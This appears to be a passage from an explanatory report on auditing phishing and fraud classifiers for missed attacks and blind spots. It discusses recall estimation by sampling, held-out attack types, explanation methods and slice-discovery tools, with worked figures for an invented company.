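The simple classifier with a constant of −7 gives an ordinary email a score of about 0.001. If B has a weight of 3, adding it to that email multiplies the odds of phishing by about 20 but raises the score only to 0.018. The same weight would raise another email's score from 0.50 to 0.95. The auditor should therefore record the change in the total z as well as the change in the score. For any model that outputs a probability p, z is log(p/(1 − p)).

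This test helps separate the explanations for a miss. If adding B never changes z, the filter has learned nothing about B, and a lower threshold won't help. If B raises z but the email still passes, the filter has learned something about B, but the threshold is too high or the weight is too small. The auditor should repeat the test on many emails, since a neural network or a set of trees may use B only in combination with another feature, such as whether the sender has invoiced the company before.

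The right result is sometimes a low score. In the invented company, only 20% of emails with B alone are phishing, so with a good filter, adding a change of bank details to an ordinary email would move its score to about 0.2. An auditor would be wrong to expect the filter to block that email.

Unrealistic edits can make the results meaningless. Suppose the auditor removes signal A by replacing a link to a new domain with a link to an old one, but leaves the domain's reputation score and registration record as they were. The filter then scores a combination that never occurs in real mail, and the result is weak evidence of how it handles real attacks. Deleting a value can also distort the result, because a filter may treat missing data as suspicious. In payment data, an auditor who changes one amount should also update the card's average spending and every other feature that depends on that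 amount.

An edit can also leave traces that the filter detects instead of the signal. This may have happened when Le and colleagues pasted coloured patches onto images of skin lesions. To check for this, the auditor can make a control edit, such as changing the delivery address in the same way. If the score moves just as much, the filter is probably reacting to the editing. The auditor can also ask reviewers whether they can tell the edited emails from real ones.

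Writing each example in a pair as a whole avoids some of these problems. *TeleAntiFraud 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for phone fraud, includes pairs of calls that share a setup. In one pair, a caller claiming to be from a bank's card-security team tells a freelance designer about a strange overseas transaction. One call becomes a fraud and the other stays lawful. A detector that flags both is reacting to the setup, which honest banks also use.

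Researchers can plant a whole pattern instead of a single signal. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) added a recurring fraud involving several accounts to PaySim, a set of simulated payments. An ordinary model caught 30 of the 39 planted frauds in the test data. A model with extra features describing the links between accounts caught all 39, though recall on the original frauds fell from 89.2% to 88.4%. But payments from the same ring could appear in both the training and the test data, so the second model may have done better partly because it had already seen some of the rings.

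### Leaving a type out of training

Engineers can test how a filter handles an attack it has never seen by removing every example of that attack from the training data, retraining the filter and testing it on the removed examples. *SENet* (Ozen, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) used this method on an image classifier for scam web pages such as fake virus warnings and fake lotteries. Its 7,484 screenshots came from 74 campaigns, each a group of pages with a common theme and look. The researchers first tested the classifier on randomly chosen pages, then left out ten campaigns one at a time.

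| Test | Scam pages | Caught at the default threshold | Caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 500 | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| All ten left-out campaigns | 597 | 88.6% | 92.5% |
| Campaign 1 | 110 | 82.7% | 97.3% |
| Campaign 2 | 60 | 18.3% | 87.0% |
| The other eight | 427 | 100% | 100% |

The random test did not reveal the problem, because nearly every test page had closely related pages in the training data. The combined figure of 88.6% doesn't describe any of the ten campaigns well. Campaign 2 accounts for 49 of the 68 misses. Its pages were almost blank, so they lacked the striking visuals that the classifier relied on elsewhere.

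Campaign 2 also shows why the threshold matters. At the default setting, the classifier caught 11 of its 60 pages and wrongly flagged three of 500 harmless ones. At a threshold that allowed five false alarms, it would have caught about 52. (This matches the 87% in the paper's results table, but the paper's discussion gives about 70%.) So the classifier had picked up useful evidence about these pages but scored them a little too low. However, a company has to choose its threshold before it sees a new campaign, and Ozen and colleagues chose this one using the test results. They also used the test data to pick the best saved version of each model, which makes all the figures look better than they should.

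Leaving out a campaign is a less strict test of a filter than leaving out a type, because other campaigns of the same type can stay in the training data. Campaign 2, for example, tried to trick visitors into allowing notifications, and the data contained seven campaigns of that kind. *State Of The Art In Open-Set Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) applied the stricter test to systems that detect fake irises shown to eye scanners, leaving out each of seven attack types in turn. The models failed to generalise to the missing type every time. Its authors object to claims of generalisation that rest on a new dataset of the same kind of fake, such as patterned contact lenses from another source.

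Such tests can require a lot of retraining. *Detecting Unknown DGAs without Context Information* (2022) studied domain names that malware generates to contact its operators. With 94 families of names and five repetitions, each classifier design needed 470 training runs. The paper weighted every family equally when averaging the results, so the large families couldn't dominate. A bank that sorts its fraud into a dozen types could run the same kind of test with far less computing.

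The result is most useful when compared with the recall of the ordinary filter, which is trained with the examples included. If both filters have high recall, other signals are already enough to catch the attack. If only the ordinary filter has high recall, it needs labelled examples of each new variant soon after it appears. In the invented company, both filters would have zero recall on emails with only B, which would show that the ordinary filter had learned nothing from the 10 examples.

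Even when they don't hold out a type, engineers should train on older items and test on newer ones, because a filter in use can't be trained on future items. They should also put each campaign entirely in either the training or the test set. Otherwise, a gang active in both periods will make the filter look better than it is. The study of hijacked employee accounts went further by testing partly on organisations excluded from training. Removing near-duplicates and testing on other datasets serve a similar purpose.

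### Checking what the filter let through

All these tests use attacks that someone has already found. If the filter found most of them, they will mostly be attacks it is good at finding, and measured recall will be too high. Having people label a sample of the items the filter let through corrects this. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes the equivalent method for document searches, which involves sampling both the selected and rejected documents, estimating how many relevant ones each group contains, and calculating recall from the two totals.

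In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a keyword filter for toxic online comments and ran it on 1.7 million comments that people had already labelled. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but its recall was only 33%.

Toxic comments made up 4.1% of what that filter let through. Missed phishing is far rarer. The invented company's filter passes 998,500 emails, and 100 of them, about one in 10,000, are phishing. A random sample of 10,000 passed emails would contain one missed attack on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none.

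Finding none is weak evidence. If a share p of the passed emails are phishing, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If reviewers read 10,000 passed emails and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that fewer than three in 10,000 passed emails are attacks. Among a million passed emails, that still allows about 300 missed attacks. The filter caught 900, so its recall could be as low as 75%.

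Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how the cost depends on the base rate. To estimate a recall of r with a standard error of w, the number of random items that people must label is roughly

r(1 − r) / (w² × base rate)

Measuring the company's overall recall of 90% with an interval of plus or minus five points would require about 138,000 labels. Phishing emails with only signal B are 100 times rarer than phishing as a whole, so collecting 246 of them by random sampling would require reading about 25 million emails.

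Weighted sampling is much cheaper. The auditor checks more of the items that seem likely to be attacks, then corrects for having done so by dividing each result by the item's chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. It gives each post the weight

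views × (risk score + ε)

The small constant ε gives even a post with a very low score some chance of selection. The resulting estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that reports are a poor guide to what a filter misses.

Wei and colleagues tested a related design that divides items into bins by score, labels a few from each bin, and then takes more labels from the bins where they vary most. At best, it needed about half as many labels as random sampling. They point out that a bad scoring model makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias its estimates. According to *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), the scores of classifiers for rare categories are often unreliable, which is a reason to expect some inefficiency.

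The auditor should select emails for review by whether they have signal B, not by the filter's score, because emails with B score the same as ordinary mail. If the filter already receives B as a feature, reviewers can read all 50 passed emails that have it, and they will find the 10 attacks.

If B appears only in the text, reviewers have to rely on a rough search. Suppose a search for payment details picks out 10,000 of the passed emails, including nine of the 10 attacks. Reviewers read 2,000 of these, so each attack they find counts as five, and they should find about two. Random sampling would take about 180,000 emails to find as many. Reviewers also read 2,000 of the other 988,500 emails to check for attacks the search missed. Each of those emails counts as 494, so finding a single attack would add 494 to the estimate. If they find none, there could still be almost 1,500. Weighted sampling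 requires less reading because it relies on the search, but it can't measure well the attacks that the search doesn't find.

Labelling errors can outnumber real attacks in an audit, as they can in training. Dobi and colleagues, who use a language model to label posts, calculate that if 0.1% of posts break a rule and the model wrongly marks 0.1% of the others, about half of the violations it reports will be false. In a random sample of emails the company's filter passed, the same error rate would produce 10 false alarms for every real attack. A person should therefore confirm each supposed miss before anyone counts it.

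### Keeping the audit current

Audits go out of date because attackers change their methods. The framework Deng published in August 2026 combines random audits with an assumed limit on how fast risk can rise, and it penalizes older evidence. A company using it fixes its model and a list of possible thresholds in advance, and audits payments at random, each with the same known probability. It must choose which past audits to count before looking at the errors in them. It then automatically approves only payments below a threshold that the evidence supports and sends the rest to reviewers.

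Even when the audits find no fraud, the company needs at least this many of them:

n = log δ / log(1 − (α − ρ))

α is the highest fraud rate the company will accept among approved payments, ρ is the allowance for a rise in risk since the audits, and δ is the accepted chance of a wrong decision. With α at 1%, δ at 5% and no allowance, n is 299. An allowance of half a percentage point doubles it to 598. In practice n must be larger, because the framework spreads δ over many thresholds and dates.

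Deng tested the framework by replaying old online payments, card payments and Bitcoin transactions in order, revealing an outcome only if a simulated audit had selected that item and a waiting period had passed. On one day in the online payment data, 6,643 past audits had found 85 frauds, which put the upper limit on the fraud rate at 1.91%, just below the permitted 2%. That day, the framework approved 2,777 payments and sent 490 to reviewers, who also had to audit 308 of the approved ones. Of the approved payments, 41 (1.48%) were fraudulent.

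More auditing did not always reduce the total amount of human review. When outcomes arrived after three days and 5% of the online payments were audited, people had to review 27.0% of the payments in total, because the evidence supported less automation. Auditing 10% cut this total to 23.2%, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%. In the card data, a seven-hour delay in outcomes reduced the availability of any approval from 25.4% to 2.9%.

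The framework's weak point is its allowance, the assumed limit on how much risk can rise. In a separate simulation, the framework wrongly approved unsafe groups of payments in at most about 4% of trials when the allowance was correct, but in up to 61% when it was half the correct value. Past audits were too sparse to set a useful allowance. The framework also failed a test Deng had specified in advance, which used synthetic bank account applications. At the largest allowance, it should have sent every application to a person, but it still automated 99.2% of them.

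A company could apply the same arithmetic to one type of attack. To show that fewer than 1% of its passed emails with signal B are phishing, the invented company would need to audit at least 299 of them and find no phishing. It would have to process almost six million emails to collect that many. But a fifth of the passed emails with signal B are phishing, so a random sample of 14 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one attack.

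## Searching for blind spots that nobody has named

The audits described so far start from an attack that someone already knows about. An auditor who has never thought about changed bank details would not add them to test emails or search for them in the mail that the filter let through. The auditor might find such an email in a random sample, but only after reading a great many others. Researchers have therefore built tools that try to find weaknesses nobody has suggested, but they disagree about how well these tools work.

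### What an explanation of a score leaves out

Feature attribution, a common way to explain a classifier's score, estimates how much each input moved the score. This is simple in a logistic regression, where a feature's contribution to the total z is its weight times its value. For neural networks, researchers use approximations, many of which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly.

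If signal B has a weight of zero, its attribution is zero in every email. An auditor who already suspects B can look it up and see that the filter ignores it. But attribution doesn't show which features the filter should have used, so an auditor who doesn't suspect B can't distinguish it from the features that the filter is right to ignore, which also have zero attribution.

Ranking features by their average influence does not solve this, because a low rank could mean that the filter gives a signal too little weight or just that the signal is rare. Suppose the invented company's filter had learned both signals well, with weights of 9.7 for A and 7.9 for B. A's average contribution would still be about 37 times as large, because A appears in 1,500 of the million emails and B in only 50.

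Attribution can still help indirectly by showing that the filter depends on A. The auditor could then calculate recall separately for phishing emails with and without A. The filter catches 870 of the 900 phishing emails with A, but only 30 of the 100 without it. An auditor who read the 70 missed emails without A would find 10 changes of bank details. Finding B this way takes little effort, but it works only if the company already knows that those 70 emails were phishing.

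### Explanations of planted artifacts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations expose a shortcut the user does not know about. They used hand and knee x-rays and dog photographs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images for one class.

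They counted a model as relying on the artifact if adding it to images of other classes changed more than 85% of the predictions to the planted class, and as normal if it changed less than 10%. They then scored the similarity of attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered most. A score of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for the hospital tag on hand x-rays.

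| Attribution method | Tagged image, model that relies on the tag: similarity to a map marking only the tag | Untagged image: similarity between the two models' maps | Tagged image, normal model: similarity to a map marking only the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

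When the image contained the tag and the model relied on it, the maps highlighted it fairly well. But they also tended to highlight the tag when the model didn't use it, which would be a false alarm. All the methods did poorly with the blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution does not reveal an unknown tag. For three of the four methods, the scores on untagged images support this less strongly than they may seem to, because scores of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two models' maps looked quite different. But an auditor usually has no clean model for comparison, and an odd-looking map of an untagged image would not suggest a hospital tag.

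The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how much a model depends on an idea the user specifies, such as stripes, so the user has to think of stripes first. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. It can expose an artifact if the auditor starts from an image that contains that artifact.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and only some participants received a warning about possible artifacts. These are the median ratings:

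| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Model with a shortcut, no warning | Model with a shortcut, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people who had not been warned somewhat more wary of the faulty model, but they did not clearly reject it, since a rating of 3 is neutral. Only people who had been warned and saw concept explanations clearly rejected it.

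All these tests used images. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar study of text by Bastings and colleagues, in which how well attribution worked depended on the task, the artifact and the dataset.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that explanations often contain evidence of an unknown shortcut, but that people cannot see that evidence. They replaced the human user with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the model being explained relies on an artifact.

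For each artifact, the experiment used 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, all trained on simple computer-generated shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind and was tested on the other 30. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

With attribution maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98% of the time on the other. Across the two datasets, it was right 68% to 89% of the time with influential training examples and 57% to 74% of the time with concepts. On the easier dataset, attribution maps revealed the shortcut even for images that lacked the artifact and belonged to unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see nothing obviously wrong with those maps.

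They also criticise the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used, because on the measure for a known artifact, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 and perfect maps scored 1.000. That is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't affect the study of 200 people.

The two results are compatible because Cardozo and colleagues' classifier learned from 140 models whose reliance on the artifact was already known, and an auditor has no such models. Someone had to choose the artifact to create them. Similarly, a company that trained many filters to use B and many others to ignore it would already know about B. A detector trained on a wide range of planted faults might recognise a new one, but Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate detector for each artifact, so they did not test this.

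### Grouping a classifier's mistakes

Automated slice discovery starts from a classifier's mistakes instead of its explanations. A slice is a subset of the data that shares a describable property, such as phishing emails about parcel deliveries. The search has four steps:

1. Embed each item, which means turning it into a list of numbers so that items with similar content have similar numbers.
2. Cluster the items by both their content and the kind of mistake the classifier made on them.
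3. Describe what the items in each cluster have in common.
4. Confirm the description by collecting new items that fit it and measuring the classifier's accuracy on them.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, automated the first three steps. For photographs, they used embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which places pictures and phrases in the same space. Domino then chooses clusters that make the data as probable as possible. Each item contributes the logarithm of

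sum over clusters j of [P(j) × P(embedding | j) × P(label | j)^γ × P(prediction | j)^γ]

The setting γ controls how much the classifier's mistakes affect the clustering. At zero, the clusters depend only on content. If γ is high, a cluster may contain items that have little in common except that the classifier got them wrong in the same way.

Domino describes a cluster by taking the cluster's average embedding and subtracting the average for its most common class. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one closest to the difference. In the invented company, a perfect result would be a cluster of missed emails with a description like "new bank details".

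Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, using photographs, chest x-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had at least one known slice on which the model did badly. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For rare slices in photographs, its top phrase was the right name or a synonym 35% of the time, and the right name was among its top ten phrases 57% of the time.

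In their comparison of embeddings on photographs, using classifiers they had actually trained, embeddings from outside models did nearly 15 percentage points better than the classifier's own. The gap between CLIP and the classifier's own embeddings was much smaller when the fault was reliance on a misleading feature, because a classifier has to represent a feature to rely on it. A filter that ignores B may not represent B at all, so a company looking for this kind of blind spot should probably use an outside model.

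The rare slices in these tests made up between 1% and 10% of their class. Signal B, at 1% of phishing, is at the difficult end of that range. Eyuboglu and colleagues list weaker slices as a problem for future work and warn that a tool like Domino could give users false confidence about the slices it misses.

### How many planted blind spots the searches find

A benchmark can count missed blind spots only if its designers know all of them. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) met this condition in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* with SpotCheck, which generates images of simple shapes. The classifier must detect whether an image contains a square. To create a blind spot, they mislabeled every training image with a certain combination of properties, such as a square and a circle together.

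The researchers built 100 datasets and models, each with one to three blind spots. The models were about 99% accurate on other images and almost always wrong on images in the blind spots. A search method succeeded if its groups of images covered at least 80% of a blind spot. A group counted only if at least 80% of its images came from that blind spot. In a second test, on ordinary photographs, the researchers lowered both requirements to 50%.

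| Method | Blind spots found, simple shapes | False discoveries, simple shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues' own method, reduces the classifier's embedding to two dimensions before clustering. Even PlaneSpot missed about half of the planted blind spots in photographs, despite the easier standard. The photographs may also have contained unknown natural blind spots, so the researchers could not calculate false discoveries there.

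Every method did worse when a model had more blind spots, often because the method merged several into one group. Most methods also did worse on blind spots with narrower definitions, which contain fewer images. Both findings are discouraging for fraud filters, which may have many weaknesses, some affecting very few cases.

Mislabelled mail can cause blind spots in phishing filters too, but Plumb and colleagues ran the search methods on a correctly labelled test set. An email provider would usually have to search data with the same labelling errors that caused the blind spot.

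### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Finding a group of mistakes is useful only if someone can work out what the mistakes have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer-science students. Each student saw 12 groups of photographs in which an image classifier had often missed an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of mistakes. The students had to describe the kind of image on which the classifier did badly.

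This produced 180 hypotheses. The researchers then looked for more images that fitted each description and found enough to check 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the classifier's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Average number of images, out of 20, that fitted the student's description |
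|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino was significantly better than a random selection of mistakes. PlaneSpot had found more of the planted blind spots than Domino in Plumb and colleagues' benchmark, so success there may not predict how much a method helps people.

Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when most of a group's images fitted the student's description. When at least 15 of the 20 images did, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. Three students saw each group, but all three gave the same explanation for only 25% of the groups from these two methods, and they gave three different explanations for 30%.

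A convincing description of a blind spot can be wrong, probably because it is based only on emails selected for being missed. Suppose that 200 phishing emails pose as messages from delivery companies and that the filter misses 20 of them. Its recall on these emails is 90%, the same as its overall recall. But a method that looks for mistakes may put those 20 in one group, and a reviewer who sees the group will conclude that the filter can't recognise phishing emails about parcels. That description would fit all 20 emails, but it would be wrong because the filter catches the other 180.

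The confirmation step guards against this, but it requires more examples that fit the description. A keyword search for "bank details" would miss an email that asks for payment "to the account below". *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, which uses a language model to find such examples by meaning. Someone must supply the description, so SemSlicer can test a suspicion about B but not produce one.

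Payment data make the description step easier because most features already have names, so a program can test conditions such as "new device and foreign merchant". However, a filter with 1,000 yes-or-no features has about 500,000 possible pairs, and even if none were a real weakness, about 25,000 would look significant at the usual 5% level. Confirming apparent weaknesses on new payments is therefore essential here too.

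### Forming groups without labels

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) adapted Domino for data whose true labels are unknown. Their version clusters items using only their content and the classifier's predictions. They tried it on chest x-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, and on photographs of skin lesions.

In a first test, researchers planted two artifacts in the x-rays and treated one as known and the other as hidden. The hidden artifact caused a larger gap in accuracy, but comparing images with and without the known artifact did not reveal it. The clusters did reveal this gap, although the method that produced them had no information about either artifact.

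On the original x-rays, the method found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups had around 90%. Sorting the patients by recorded details such as age and sex did not reveal any group with accuracy that low.

The most striking result came from the skin data, where the classifier was only 5% accurate on a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions. Nearly all of its errors were false alarms rather than missed cancers, because it got about 700 of the 738 lesions wrong and only 17 were malignant.

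The clustering may have produced this group largely by collecting lesions that the classifier flagged. Malignant lesions are rare in the dataset, so most flagged lesions would be benign and accuracy on the group would be low. If the classifier had flagged all 738, its accuracy on them would have been 2.3%. The groups tended to share visual traits such as colour, so the result may also reflect a real type of lesion that confuses the classifier. A fraud filter would probably produce similar groups of false alarms when fraud is rare, which could be useful to know about but would not reveal missed fraud.

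### When missed attacks count as correct decisions

Bissoto and colleagues still needed true labels to measure accuracy once they had the groups. Missing labels are the main obstacle to using slice discovery on phishing. Suppose users of the invented company's email report only one of the 10 phishing emails with signal B that the filter missed. The other nine are labelled "legitimate", which matches the filter's decision, so slice discovery would count them as correct. Even if a cluster contained exactly the 50 emails with B, the filter would appear 98% accurate on them.

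Card fraud is more promising, because a bank could wait for most disputes to arrive and then search for groups of missed frauds.

An email provider could cluster unlabelled mail and have reviewers check some emails from each group, which would be more focused than sampling all the passed mail at random. Whether this works depends on the size of the groups. If one group contained only the 50 emails with B, even a small sample would probably include an attack. But Bissoto and colleagues used 15 groups, and dividing the company's 998,500 passed emails into 15 would put about 67,000 in each, so ten attacks in one group would be about one email in 6,700.

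### Looking for strange behaviour instead of mistakes

In *FRAUDGUESS*, Cordeiro, Lee and Faloutsos (2025) look for unusual behaviour, which does not require known mistakes. They worked with more than a million card transactions from an unnamed financial institution that already had a classifier for known types of fraud. They assumed that fraudsters often automate their work and therefore repeat themselves.

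The system calculates four numbers for each card: the number of transactions, the number of distinct amounts, the number of distinct time gaps between consecutive transactions, and the median amount. A card with 100 payments exactly five seconds apart would have only one distinct time gap.

FRAUDGUESS then plots these features against each other in pairs, using colour to show how many cards share each position. An analyst circles any cards that lie far from the rest and names the group. The analyst can also open a dashboard that shows a card's merchants, amounts and timing.

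The researchers found three behaviours that the institution's experts had not known about:

| Behaviour | What the cards had in common | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Double Machine-gun" | Regular timing and repeated amounts | Experts judged the first two behaviours fraudulent or highly suspicious |
| "Penny Hunter" | Regular timing and mostly small amounts | As above |
| "Bursty Poster" | Regular timing only | No such confirmation |

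One card had made 66 payments, mostly of $0.99 to the same small merchant and about three minutes apart. The institution had treated the payments as honest, but its experts confirmed they were fraudulent after FRAUDGUESS raised an alarm. Cordeiro and colleagues say that the first two behaviours led to the discovery of hundreds of fraudulent transactions that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

This is the most direct evidence here that a search can find types of fraud that nobody had named. The institution's records would have been little help, because they listed the payments as honest. But the search did rely on prior knowledge. Cordeiro and colleagues used past fraud labels to help select features, and they used their theory about repetition to decide what kind of pattern to look for.

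The theory also determines what the system can miss. A single email about changed bank details involves no burst of activity, and the resulting payment may look like any other supplier payment. Unusual behaviour can also be innocent, such as when a business uses a card for frequent small automatic charges. Experts have to investigate the cards that an analyst marks, which leaves them less time for ordinary alerts.

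### Checking the data before training a classifier

In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts in the training data without using a classifier. They study encrypted network traffic, where software has to identify an application or a piece of malware without reading the contents of its messages. Classifiers can do this using details of how the traffic was recorded, such as a timestamp or network address, which may identify an application in one dataset but be useless elsewhere.

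Their system, BiasSeeker, extracts the fields of each packet and measures how strongly each field is associated with the label. It uses adjusted mutual information (AMI):

AMI = (I − E) / (max(H_field, H_label) − E)

I is how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label, and E is the value of I expected by chance. H_field and H_label measure how uncertain the field and the label are on their own. A score near 0 means almost no association, and a score of 1 means the field and the label determine each other.

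An expert then examines the highest-ranking fields and sorts the suspicious ones into three types. Some leak the label because of how researchers collected the data. Others contain absolute values that identify a particular device or session. The rest reflect network conditions that happen to vary with the label.

The tests depend on the type. The researchers replace absolute values with relative ones and check how far the AMI falls. For fields that reflect network conditions, they compare each class across two datasets to see whether the field behaves the same way in both. They can also hide a field and measure how much a classifier's performance changes. Wang and colleagues applied the framework to 19 public datasets, including several of malware traffic.

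The approach should also work well on artifacts in phishing datasets. For example, in the datasets where only the phishing addresses have paths, it would rank the presence of a path near the top before anyone trained a filter. An expert would still have to judge whether the feature was an artifact, because strong features that really do distinguish phishing also rank highly.

BiasSeeker is much less suitable for finding neglected signals. In the invented company's mail, A has an AMI of about 0.52 and B about 0.006, so B would be far down the list. It also discards fields that hardly vary before it ranks the rest, which could remove both signals because so little of the mail is phishing.

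Ranking fields one at a time can also miss evidence that depends on a combination. Two fields can each be uninformative alone and still predict the label together, as a new payee account and a long-standing supplier might. Wang and colleagues argue that any field a model uses as a shortcut must be associated with the label, but neither field in such a pair is associated with it on its own.
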